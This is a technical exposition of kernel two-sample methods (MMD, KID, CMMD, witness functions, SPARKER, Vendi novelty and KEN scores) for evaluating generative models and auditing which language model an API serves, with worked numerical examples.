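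A small p-value shows that the distributions differ, but it doesn't show that the difference matters. No generator is perfect, so almost every comparison will be significant if the sample is large enough. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the MMD between two real sets of the same size next to the generator's score, to give a sense of scale.

### Published scores that are MMDs

Several standard scores for generative models are estimates of MMD² with a fixed embedding and a fixed kernel.

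| Score | Samples | Embedding | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Inception Distance (KID) | Images | Inception | Cubic: (⟨x, y⟩/d + 1)³ |
| CMMD | Images | CLIP | Gaussian, σ = 10 |
| Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) | Audio clips | An audio network such as PANNs | Gaussian, σ = median distance between reference samples |
| Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD) | Texts | GPT-2-large | Gaussian, σ = half the median distance in a separate set of real texts |

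*Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced KID as an alternative to FID. In the KID kernel, d is the length of the embedding vector, which is 2,048 for Inception. The paper uses a cubic kernel partly because it has no bandwidth to tune, and partly because some of the generators tested had been trained with other MMD kernels, and scoring with those kernels would have favored them. To save time, evaluators usually compute KID on several small random subsets and average the results.

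Expanding the cube shows what KID measures. With u = ⟨x, y⟩/d, the kernel is 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³. The constant cancels between the two sets, and the other terms compare the first, second and third moments. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, write the result as

KID = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

where Δμ is the difference between the ordinary means of the embeddings, and ΔM₂ and ΔM₃ are the differences between the second and third moments. A set that lacks a mode changes KID only through these averages. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID to compare predicted and real microscope images, warns for this reason that a low KID does not show that the predictions cover the full range of real cells. The cubic kernel is also not normalized, so KID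 is not a sum of squared frequency differences, even for perfectly separate modes.

Jayasumana and colleagues designed CMMD for text-to-image models, whose images are more varied than the 1,000 classes Inception was trained on. They multiply the estimate by 1,000 for readability, so a CMMD of 0.7 means an MMD² of 0.0007. In their main test, they compared a full version of the image generator Muse with one they had weakened by stopping its refinement steps early. Human raters saw pairs of images for 1,633 prompts and preferred the full version 92.5% of the time.

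| Score (lower is better) | Full model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID both scored the weakened model as better, and only CMMD matched the raters' ranking. KID is also an MMD, so replacing the Fréchet distance with MMD was not enough to rank the models correctly. The experiment does not separate the effect of CLIP from that of the Gaussian kernel, and it covers only one pair of models.

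KAD applies the same idea to sound. *SsgCaps* (2026), a dataset for evaluating generated sound scenes, presents KAD as a way to avoid the Gaussian assumption of the Fréchet Audio Distance, the audio counterpart of FID. However, *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (2026) reports that KAD's agreement with listeners depends strongly on which version of the PANNs network supplies the embeddings and on how the evaluator computes the median distance. Even when both choices matched those of KAD's creators, the Fréchet distance agreed better with listeners' ratings of whole systems than KAD did.

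Jiang and colleagues built KTD to catch repetition that improves conventional text scores. KTD was 1.020 for 1,024 copies of one passage, 0.939 for near-copies with changed names and numbers, and 0.000 for a second set of real texts. It was only 0.029 for a mixture of internally repetitive texts and texts stitched together from unrelated passages, although every text in the mixture was faulty.

These scores are usually reported without a test, so readers cannot tell which differences the sample was large enough to detect. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used the default KID and KAD kernels in permutation tests. With 780 samples per set, both kernels reliably detected a shift in the mean but missed several other changes.

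### Checking which model an API serves

MMD does not require an embedding network, because it works with any valid kernel, including one that compares strings of text directly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses such a kernel to check whether a provider that sells access to a language model is running the model it advertises. Customers reach the model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns a completion, so they see only the completions. To save money, the provider might quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. It might also fine-tune the model or add a hidden watermark to its text. All of these change the distribution of completions.

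The customer collects completions from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether the two sets differ. The kernel is zero for completions of different prompts. For two completions of the same prompt, it is the number of positions where their tokens match. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match in three of four positions, if each word is one token. Gao and colleagues call this the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts mismatches.

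The Hamming kernel is not characteristic, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "red ball" or "blue cube" with equal probability, and another answers "red cube" or "blue ball". Both begin with "red" half the time and end with "ball" half the time, so the MMD is 0, although the models never give the same answer. A kernel that equals 1 for identical completions and 0 otherwise is characteristic and would separate them. But long completions almost never repeat exactly, so in a small sample nearly all of this kernel's values are 0 and the test has almost no power. The Hamming kernel gives a more powerful test in that case, even though it is not characteristic.

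In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages, with completions of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 completions per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. Its power was much lower against 16-bit precision, the mildest quantization they tried. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code rather than encyclopedia text. Models that split text into different tokens must be compared character by character. In that setting, the test detected every substitution of one model for another, except between members of the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

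They then audited 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024, all serving versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models. They counted an endpoint as failing only if its output differed significantly from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the model, and eleven failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some deviations were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the MMD² between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the original was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every endpoint from Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

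A failed test shows that the distribution has changed, but not how. Gao and colleagues had to read the completions to learn that Perplexity's were less varied. Its endpoint kept giving the same publisher and year when asked several times to continue the same book reference, while the original model varied them. A large MMD also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their difference in accuracy, partly because two models can both fail in different ways.

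Later work found the test less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that for smaller models, the test's power to detect quantization stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, no better than the false alarm rate. It also found that the MMD between two installations of the same model can be large because different serving software produces slightly different text, so a provider could fail the test while running exactly the advertised model.

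Other methods use more information than the completions alone. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, which requires a local copy of the model whose token probabilities the auditor can see. For each prompt, the auditor takes one completion from the API and about 100 from the local copy, then ranks the API's completion among them. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. In DiFR's own method, the provider and the auditor share the random seed, which makes the output nearly deterministic. The auditor can then check a completion almost token by token instead of comparing distributions, but the provider has to cooperate.

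### Why a small missing mode barely changes MMD

Suppose the real data follow the mixture (1 − ε)A + εB, where B is a rare mode and A is everything else, and the generator produces only A. The kernel mean of a mixture is the same mixture of kernel means, so the difference between the data and the generator is

(1 − ε)μ_A + εμ_B − μ_A = ε(μ_B − μ_A)

Squaring its length gives

MMD²(data, generator) = ε² MMD²(A, B)

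Jiang and colleagues derive this result and note that MMD²(A, B) is at most 2 for a Gaussian kernel. The generator's MMD² is therefore at most 0.0002 if it omits a mode with a frequency of 1%, and at most 0.000002 if the frequency is 0.1%. The bound is also 0.0002 if 1% of a generator's samples are garbage and the rest are perfect. A dishonest API provider would benefit too, because sending only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model reduces the MMD² to a hundredth of what a full substitution would produce.

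The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to generator is the average, over real samples, of the logarithm of the real probability divided by the generator's probability. If A and B do not overlap, the generator gives every sample of B a probability of zero, so the KL divergence, unlike the MMD, is infinite however small ε is. A tiny MMD is therefore not evidence that the generator covers the data. However, the KL divergence is not a practical substitute, because many generators do not provide a way to compute the probabilities it requires.

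Whether a small MMD² is detectable depends on how much the estimate varies by chance. Let k̃ be the centred kernel, which is the inner product of two feature vectors after subtracting the kernel mean from each:

k̃(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x) − μ, φ(x′) − μ⟩

When P and Q are equal and both sets have n samples, the estimator is essentially an average over pairs i ≠ j of

h = k̃(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k̃(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k̃(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k̃(xⱼ, yᵢ)

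Gretton and colleagues show that its variance is 2E[h²]/n(n − 1). The four terms of h are uncorrelated, and each has the mean square E[k̃²], so E[h²] = 4E[k̃²] and

Var ≈ 8E[k̃²]/n²

For perfectly tight and separate modes with frequencies pᵢ, working out the average gives E[k̃²] = Σpᵢ² − 2Σpᵢ³ + (Σpᵢ²)².

Now suppose a dataset has 100 such modes, each with a frequency of 0.01, and a generator omits one and produces the other 99 equally often. The missing mode contributes 0.01² = 0.0001 to MMD², and the slight excess in the others adds 0.000001. E[k̃²] is 0.01 − 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.0099, so if the real and generated distributions were identical, the standard deviation of the estimate would be √0.0792/n, or about 0.28/n.

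| Samples per set | MMD² | Standard deviation under chance | MMD² in standard deviations | Expected count in the missing mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 | 0.36 | 10 real, 0 generated |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000028 | 3.6 | 100 real, 0 generated |

With 1,000 samples per set, a test at the 5% level would detect the loss of a whole mode about 10% of the time, which is only slightly above its false alarm rate. With 10,000 samples per set, it would detect the loss more than 90% of the time.

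The last column suggests that counting the samples in a single mode works better. With 1,000 samples per set, about ten real samples and no generated ones fall in the missing mode. If the mode were equally common in both distributions, each of those ten samples would be equally likely to come from either set, and the chance of all ten coming from the same set would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. Counting samples in the right mode thus gives strong evidence at a sample size where MMD gives almost none, because MMD also includes the random fluctuations of the other 99 modes.

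An analyst who counts all 100 modes and reports the most extreme one, instead of choosing a mode in advance, should multiply the p-value by 100, which raises it from 0.002 to 0.2. But with 2,000 samples per set, the expected counts are 20 and 0, and the corrected p-value is about 0.0002. Unlike MMD, counting also requires the samples to be sorted into modes first.

The advantage grows as modes become rarer. With 1,000 equal modes and one missing from one set, MMD² would need about 320,000 samples per set to reach 3.6 standard deviations. With only 10,000 samples per set, the expected counts for that mode would still be 10 in one set and 0 in the other.

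## Finding the samples responsible for a difference

A significant MMD does not identify the samples responsible for it, but the direction from one kernel mean to the other can. Comparing a sample's feature vector with this direction shows which set the sample resembles more.

### The witness function

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the candidate samples and y₁, …, yₘ the reference samples. The witness function at a point t is the inner product of φ(t) with the difference between the two kernel means:

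f(t) = ⟨φ(t), μ_cand − μ_ref⟩ = (1/n) Σ k(t, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(t, yⱼ)

In words, it is the average similarity of t to the candidate set minus its average similarity to the reference set. The version in the definition of MMD is also divided by the MMD, which does not change the ranking of samples. To use it:

1. Compute f at every sample in both sets, leaving out each sample's similarity to itself.
2. Sort the samples by f.
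3. Look at both ends of the list. The highest values belong to kinds of sample that are more common in the candidate set, and the lowest to kinds that are more common in the reference set.

Step 1 has to include both sets because a generator that omits a mode has no samples of it to show.

In the five-mode example, with the generator as the candidate set, f is the difference in frequency: +0.10 at A, +0.05 at B, −0.10 at C, −0.10 at D and +0.05 at E. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, point out that MMD² is the average of f over the candidate set minus its average over the reference set. Here the averages are 0.060 and 0.025, so MMD² is 0.035, as found earlier.

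The witness has the same value at C and D, although C is only halved and D is absent. The other end of the list has a similar problem, because mode A is only 1.25 times too frequent but ranks above E, which is new. Among 100 generated samples, roughly the first 50 in the ranking would come from A, and someone who stopped there would never see E.

Dividing the two average similarities instead of subtracting them gives 0.5 at C and 0 at D, which separates the two cases. But the ratio is unreliable for rare samples, because it is infinite for a sample that resembles one other candidate and nothing in the reference set. It is safer to multiply the reference average by the frequency threshold η before subtracting. With the real data as the candidate set and η = 1.5, the result is +0.05 at C, +0.10 at D and negative everywhere else.

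### Using the witness to criticise a model

In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015), Lloyd and Ghahramani proposed using the witness to find a model's faults. They tried it on two early neural generators trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They drew 3,000 images from the first, a restricted Boltzmann machine, and compared them with real images separately for each digit. They reduced the images to two dimensions, found the peaks and troughs of the witness, and looked at the images closest to those points.

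Every digit failed the MMD test with a p-value below 0.001. To check that they had not trained one unlucky model, Lloyd and Ghahramani trained 1,500 and took one image from each. The peaks still showed consistent mistakes, such as a 0 where the model should have drawn a 7. The second generator, a deep belief network, made almost no such mistakes, but the 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s at its peaks were partly faded. The digits at the troughs, which the model produced too rarely, were not faded.

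The researchers reduced the dimension to two because the witness is a difference between two density estimates, which are very noisy in high dimensions. Any difference outside those two dimensions is lost.

The witness can also miss outliers. Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to 66 historical measurements of the speed of light, deliberately ignoring two extreme values. The test gave a p-value of about 0.5, even though the model explained those two measurements very poorly. A smooth kernel responds to differences that involve many samples, and two out of 66 were too few.

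### Choosing a few locations for power

A large witness value may be unreliable, because f varies more by chance in some places than in others. Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016) account for this in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* by evaluating the witness at a few points, called test locations, chosen to make the difference easiest to detect.

For a single location v and n samples in each set, let zᵢ = k(xᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v). The average z̄ of these values is the witness at v. If s² is their variance, the test statistic is

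λ = n z̄² / s²

For J locations, each zᵢ becomes a vector of J differences, and the statistic becomes λ = n z̄ᵀS⁻¹z̄, where S is the covariance matrix of those vectors. If the two distributions are equal and n is large, λ follows a chi-squared distribution with J degrees of freedom. The test therefore needs no shuffling to set its threshold, which is 3.84 for one location at the 5% level.

In the five-mode example, the true frequencies give these values for 100 samples per set:

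| Location | Witness z̄ | Variance s² | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | 0.490 | 2.0 |
| B | +0.05 | 0.438 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.250 | 4.0 |
| D | −0.10 | 0.090 | 11.1 |
| E | +0.05 | 0.048 | 5.3 |

The absent mode D now ranks first and the new mode E second, while A has dropped to fourth. However, λ measures the strength of the evidence, which grows with the sample size. With 1,000 samples per set, even A's λ would reach about 20.

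Jitkrittum and colleagues find the locations as follows:

1. Split each set at random into a training half and a test half.
2. On the training half, adjust the locations and the bandwidth in small steps that increase λ.
3. Fix the locations and the bandwidth, compute λ on the test half and compare it with the chi-squared threshold.

They tried this on papers from the machine learning conference NIPS, describing each paper by the weights of 2,000 words. With 216 test papers on each topic, one optimised location distinguished papers on Bayesian inference from papers on deep learning in 95.4% of trials at the 1% significance level. A randomly placed location did so in 3.4% of trials, and the full MMD test in 90.6%. The optimised locations were also interpretable. When papers on Bayesian inference were compared with papers on neuroscience, the words that most often had large weights included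 "spike", "markov" and "cortex". With photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the average location emphasised the nose, the upper lip and the smile lines.

These locations were easy to read because each coordinate was a word or a pixel. A location in DINOv2's space is a list of numbers, so an analyst would have to look at the samples nearest to it. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that the analyst also has to choose the number of locations by hand. Extra locations help only if they are in different places. When Jitkrittum and colleagues compared two overlapping Gaussians, a second location added little if it was next to a well-placed first one, and the best place for it was the other region where the two samples differed.

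### Optimising the kernel

Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, keep the full MMD test but choose its kernel for power. They search for the kernel that maximises

MMD² / √V

where V is the variance of the MMD² estimate. Maximising MMD² alone would be worse, because it may favour a kernel whose estimate is large but also very noisy.

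Sutherland and colleagues' main example is a generative adversarial network trained on MNIST. Its creators had reported that paid annotators could tell its digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time. Sutherland and colleagues turned every pixel black or white to remove obvious artefacts, then trained a Gaussian kernel with a separate weight for each pixel. A test using this kernel gave a p-value of at most 0.001 on each of 100 fresh samples. At the 1% level, an ordinary Gaussian kernel detected the difference in 57% of the samples with an optimised bandwidth and 42% with the usual median bandwidth.

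The learned weights were large around the edges of the images and along a vertical line in the centre. The witness showed that the centre mattered because the generator made slightly too many slanted strokes and too few vertical 1s. A digit classifier found no difference in the proportions of the ten digits, so the fault was in the balance between slanted and vertical 1s rather than in the total number of 1s, and counting samples by digit would have missed it.

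### Why fitting and testing need different samples

Suppose the two distributions are identical and have 100 equally common modes. An analyst tries a location in each mode and reports the largest λ. At each location, λ exceeds the 5% threshold by chance about 5% of the time, so the chance that it does so at one or more locations is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. On fresh samples, λ at the chosen location has only a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. Optimising a kernel or a location searches through far more than 100 possibilities, so the risk of a false positive is even greater.

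Splitting the data fixes this. *Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) adapts test locations to treatment effects and likewise freezes them before testing. However, splitting leaves a smaller test sample, which may reduce power, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) points out.

Kübler and colleagues recover some of that power by making better use of the training half. Earlier methods used it only to choose a kernel. Kübler and colleagues use it to compute the whole witness function f, then check whether the average of f differs between the two held-out sets. They compute f once for each held-out sample and shuffle these values, so the time for each shuffle grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of samples. Their preferred witness also gives less weight to directions in which the samples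 vary a lot, for the same reason that λ divides by s².

In their experiments, an equal split usually worked best when the kernel was fixed. When they also selected a kernel, training on more than half of the data worked better. They could not say how much more, and they recommend an equal split as a general rule. With a good kernel fixed in advance and 100 samples per set, tests that used all the data had more power than those that split it. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only when there is something to learn from the data.

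The witness can come from a classifier rather than a kernel. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) shows that a test based on a classifier's accuracy is a witness test in which f takes only two values. Using the classifier's continuous output instead can increase the test's power.

### Kernels that move towards rare anomalies

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, combine movable locations with a model of the frequency ratio. Their method, SPARKER, uses a handful of Gaussian kernels, five by default in high dimensions. Kernel i has a centre cᵢ and an amplitude aᵢ, and all the kernels share a width σ. The model is

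f(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ kᵢ(t)² / Σⱼ kⱼ(t), with kᵢ(t) = exp(−‖t − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Training adjusts the centres and amplitudes to minimise

L = w Σ_ref (e^{f(y)} − 1) − Σ_cand f(x)

where w corrects for different set sizes. At a point where the candidate density is p and the reference density is q, the loss is proportional to q(e^f − 1) − pf. Setting its derivative to zero gives qe^f = p, so the ideal f is log(p/q). In the five-mode example, with the generator as the candidate set, this is 0.22 at A and −0.69 at C, while D and E would have values of minus and plus infinity. SPARKER limits the amplitudes, which keeps the fitted values finite.

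A kernel that has a positive amplitude and dominates its neighbourhood moves towards nearby candidate samples and away from nearby reference samples. These effects cancel where the two sets are balanced, so the kernels settle where the sets differ. The kernel width starts at about twice the largest distances between samples and shrinks steadily during training, so the kernels can respond to distant anomalies at first and then locate them more precisely as they narrow.

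Dividing by Σⱼ kⱼ(t) makes kernels of the same sign repel one another when they overlap. Grosso and colleagues showed this on a line with two anomalous points, at −5 and −10. Both kernels ended up at −10 without the division, but one went to each point with it.

Grosso and colleagues find SPARKER's chance level without splitting the data. They repeat the entire training on sets drawn from the anomaly-free reference, using 300 sets in their comparisons. Each repetition includes the same search, so the chance level already reflects the search's effect. They also combine the results from several widths into one test. Calibrating this way requires a reference set that is actually free of anomalies.

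At a 5% false alarm rate, SPARKER detected the change 46% of the time when 1% of a set of ImageNet photographs were replaced by images of striped textures, while methods designed for out-of-distribution samples stayed below 20%. Another experiment, at the same false alarm rate, mixed lines written by a Llama 3 model into 1,000 lines of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. When 5% of the lines were generated, SPARKER detected the change almost 100% of the time, at least five times as often as the other methods.

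The individual kernels helped explain the Dante result. One responded to lines beginning "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that never occurs in the poem. Another responded to variations on "E come quei che" ("and like those who"), which Dante does use. A single anomaly score would have flagged both groups without separating them.

Grosso and colleagues also compared 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 images from a diffusion model trained to imitate them, and found a difference with a p-value of at most 0.005. The real images were the candidate set, so positive values of f mark images the generator produces too rarely.

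### Scoring one sample at a time

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask how much one new sample would increase the diversity of a reference set. Their purpose is to recognise inputs unlike those a classifier was trained on. They measure diversity by the exponential of the Rényi kernel entropy, VS₂ = 1/Σλᵢ². The novelty of a sample x is

Δ(x) = log VS₂(set with x added) − log VS₂(set)

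Computing this does not require a new eigendecomposition. If the set has N samples and r is the average squared similarity between x and those samples, adding x changes the sum of squared eigenvalues to

(N² Σλᵢ² + 2Nr + 1) / (N + 1)²

For large N, NΔ(x) is therefore close to 2 − 2r/Σλᵢ². In the five-mode example, with the real data as the reference set, Σλᵢ² is 0.30. A sample from E scores 2.00, one from D 1.33, one from C 0.67, one from B 0 and one from A −0.67.

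The full detector computes Δ separately for each class in the training data, with a cosine kernel. To save time, it keeps only the largest eigenvalue λ_c of each class and the corresponding eigenvector u_c. For an embedding h of length 1, this gives

Δ_c(x) = log λ_c² − log[(N_c² λ_c² + 2N_c λ_c (u_cᵀh)² + 1) / (N_c + 1)²]

where N_c is the number of training samples in the class. The detector multiplies each Δ_c by N_c and by a power of the classifier's probability for that class, then adds up the results for the most probable classes. In some settings, it also subtracts a similar score for the whole training set. The cost per sample is proportional to the number of classes times the length of the embedding. With the ResNet-50 network, scoring an image took 0.78 milliseconds including the classifier itself, compared with 64.66 for RMDS++, the next most accurate method on ImageNet.

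Pasarkar and Dieng measured how often the Vendi detector gave a random out-of-distribution image a higher novelty score than a random ordinary one. Averaged over three network architectures on ImageNet, it did so 88.5% of the time, against 86.8% for RMDS++. It also had the best average of the 12 methods in the main comparison on CIFAR-10 (93.1%) and CIFAR-100 (82.3%). With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, however, ADASCALE did better, at 92.1% against the Vendi detector's 89.3%. Using only 1% of the ImageNet training data did not reduce the Vendi detector's accuracy.

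A sample can have a high novelty score without belonging to a novel mode. The score depends on how rare that kind of sample is in the reference set, not on how common it is in the candidate set. A sample from D scores 1.33 even if the generator produces D at the right rate. Each sample is also scored separately, so a thousand near-identical images of something new can receive the same scores as a thousand unrelated outliers. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparing the candidate samples with one another.

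## Splitting the difference into modes: eigenvalues of a kernel covariance difference

Suppose 1,000 of a generator's 5,000 samples resemble nothing in the real data. If they are near-copies of one another, their feature vectors all point the same way and give the generator's kernel covariance one eigenvalue of about 0.20. If they are unrelated to one another, each has its own direction and an eigenvalue of 0.0002. The eigenvalues therefore distinguish a new mode from scattered outliers. But they also include every mode the generator shares with the real data, so an analyst who wants only the new modes has to remove the shared ones.

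In *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models*, Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024) subtract one distribution's kernel covariance from another's to find the types of sample that one produces more often than the other. They call this task differential clustering.

### Subtracting one covariance from the other

Let C_X be the kernel covariance of the candidate set and C_Y that of the reference set. The method finds the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

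Λ = C_X − ηC_Y

where η ≥ 1 is the frequency threshold. Suppose mode i has frequency ωᵢ in the candidate set and γᵢ in the reference set. If the modes are perfectly tight and separate, both covariances are sums over the same perpendicular vectors eᵢ, and the subtraction works mode by mode:

Λ = Σ (ωᵢ − ηγᵢ) eᵢeᵢᵀ

Each eᵢ is an eigenvector of Λ, with eigenvalue ωᵢ − ηγᵢ. The eigenvalue is positive when the mode is more than η times as frequent in the candidate set, which is the definition of a novel mode. In the five-mode example, with the generator as the candidate set and η = 1,

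Λ = 0.10 e_A e_Aᵀ + 0.05 e_B e_Bᵀ − 0.10 e_C e_Cᵀ − 0.10 e_D e_Dᵀ + 0.05 e_E e_Eᵀ

The novel modes are A, B and E, with eigenvalues of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. C's 0.10 in the generator and D's 0.10 in the real data do not cancel in the subtraction, because they belong to different directions.

At η = 1, swapping the sets only changes the sign of every eigenvalue, so one decomposition shows both the novel and the missing modes. At higher thresholds, finding the missing modes requires a second run with the real data as the candidate set. At η = 3, for example, A has an eigenvalue of 0.50 − 1.20 = −0.70 with the generator as the candidate set, even though the generator produces too much of A.

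For real clusters, which have some width, Zhang and colleagues prove that the positive eigenvalues of Λ approximate max(ωᵢ − ηγᵢ, 0), the excess frequency of each novel mode. Their bound on the sum of the squared errors grows with the distance between a mode's centres in the two sets, the spread of the samples around those centres, and the overlap between different modes. The bound is small only if the bandwidth σ is large compared with the shifts and spreads and small compared with the gaps between modes.

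The limit also depends on η, because the spread of each reference mode is weighted by η². For a mode with a frequency of 0.1 in both sets, the total weight on its spread is 0.2 at η = 1 and 10.1 at η = 10. The guarantee is therefore much weaker at high thresholds, although the actual errors may be far below the limit.

The same kind of subtraction can compare two embeddings of one sample set, as in the SPEC method of Jalali and colleagues. *KODA* (2026) treats this comparison as an optimisation problem of finding directions along which one embedding clusters the samples strongly and the other only weakly.

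### The KEN score

To summarise the novel modes in one number, Zhang and colleagues define the Kernel-based Entropic Novelty (KEN) score. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the positive eigenvalues of Λ and S their sum. Then

KEN = Σ λᵢ log(S/λᵢ)

The ratio λᵢ/S is mode i's share of the total novelty, and the entropy of these shares is Σ (λᵢ/S) log(S/λᵢ). KEN is S times this entropy, so it rises with both the total frequency and the variety of the novel modes.

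With the generator as the candidate set and η = 1, S is 0.20 and KEN is 0.10 ln 2 + 2 × 0.05 ln 4 ≈ 0.208 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. With the sets swapped, the positive eigenvalues are 0.10 for C and 0.10 for D, so S is again 0.20 and KEN is 0.20 ln 2 ≈ 0.139. For any normalized kernel, S is the same in both directions at η = 1, because the eigenvalues of each covariance sum to 1, so those of their difference sum to 0.

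KEN can also be interpreted as a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty of an observer who holds the reference set and tries to guess the mode of each candidate sample. Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer knows the mode if the sample also occurs in the reference set, and otherwise knows nothing. With equal set sizes, the real data can account for at most 0.40/0.50 = 80% of the generator's samples from A, about 86% of those from B, all of those from C and none of those from E. That leaves 20% of the generator's samples unexplained. Half of these come from A, a quarter from B and a quarter from E, so the observer's uncertainty about an unexplained sample is 1.04 nats. Averaged over all samples, the uncertainty is 0.20 × 1.04 ≈ 0.208, which is the KEN score. A higher threshold η corresponds to a better-informed observer, who can explain η candidate samples with each reference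 sample.

The table gives the results for the five-mode example at three thresholds.

| η | Candidate set | Positive eigenvalues | S | KEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generator | A 0.10, B 0.05, E 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.208 |
| 1 | Real data | C 0.10, D 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.139 |
| 1.5 | Generator | E 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Real data | C 0.05, D 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.095 |
| 3 | Generator | E 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
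| 3 | Real data | D 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

At η = 3, KEN is 0 in both directions, even though the generator adds one mode and omits another, because a single mode has no entropy, however common it is. The same happens at η = 1 for the earlier generator that gives C's entire share to A. Λ has one positive eigenvalue of 0.20 in either direction, so both KEN scores are 0, the same as for a perfect generator, although a fifth of the real data is missing. A report that includes KEN should therefore also include the eigenvalues and S.

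Outliers cause the opposite problem. In the example of the 1,000 strange samples, S is 0.20 whether they are near-copies or unrelated, but KEN is 0 for the near-copies and 0.20 ln 1,000 ≈ 1.38 for the unrelated ones. A generator will therefore have a high KEN score if a fifth of its samples are failures and each fails in a different way. The score measures how varied the novelty is, so someone still has to look at the samples to decide whether the novelty is desirable.

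KEN is also less sensitive to changes in modes with larger eigenvalues. Its derivative with respect to λᵢ is log(S/λᵢ), which is never negative, so KEN does not fall when one novel mode becomes more common and the others stay the same. But the derivative is close to 0 for a mode that already accounts for most of S. In the five-mode example at η = 1, raising A's eigenvalue by 0.01 adds about 0.007 to KEN, while raising E's by the same amount adds about 0.014.

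### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of η = 1 keeps every excess, including the small frequency errors that all generators make. Raising η removes modes such as A and B, which are only slightly too common, and in the limit leaves only modes that are absent from the reference set.

When η is above 1, a mode's eigenvalue can be smaller than its excess frequency. With the real data as the candidate set, C has an eigenvalue of 0.05 at η = 1.5, although it is 0.10 more frequent in the real data than in the generator. Eigenvalues at two thresholds are enough to recover both frequencies. C's eigenvalue falls from 0.10 to 0.05 as η rises from 1 to 1.5, so its frequency is γ = 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 in the generator and ω = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 in the real data. C stops counting as missing at η = ω/γ = 2. D keeps its eigenvalue of 0.10 at every threshold because its frequency in the generator is 0. Running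 the method at several thresholds therefore separates under-represented modes from absent ones. It can also separate modes that tie at η = 1, as C and D do, whose eigenvectors the software might otherwise mix.

This arithmetic is only approximate for real clusters, and the analyst has to match the eigenvectors between runs by looking at the samples each one picks out.

### Computing the eigenvalues from kernel values

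With a Gaussian kernel, Λ has infinitely many rows. As with a single set, the solution is to work with a matrix that has one row per sample. For n candidate and m reference samples, let

J = [K_XX √η·K_XY; √η·K_XYᵀ η·K_YY]

The block K_XX contains the values k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n, K_YY contains k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/m, and K_XY contains k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/√(nm). Changing the sign of the last m rows gives

M = [K_XX √η·K_XY; −√η·K_XYᵀ −η·K_YY]

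Zhang and colleagues prove that M has the same positive eigenvalues as Λ when both come from the samples. To see why, let F be the matrix whose rows are φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/√n for the candidate samples and √(η/m)·φ(yⱼ)ᵀ for the reference samples. Let D be the diagonal matrix with n entries of +1 followed by m entries of −1. Then J = FFᵀ, M = DFFᵀ and Λ = FᵀDF. If Λv = λv, multiplying both sides by DF gives

M(DFv) = λ(DFv)

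so λ is also an eigenvalue of M.

Four samples are enough for a check by hand. Let the candidate set contain one sample from A and one from E, let both reference samples come from A, and let η = 1. Then

M = ½ × [1 0 1 1; 0 1 0 0; −1 0 −1 −1; −1 0 −1 −1]

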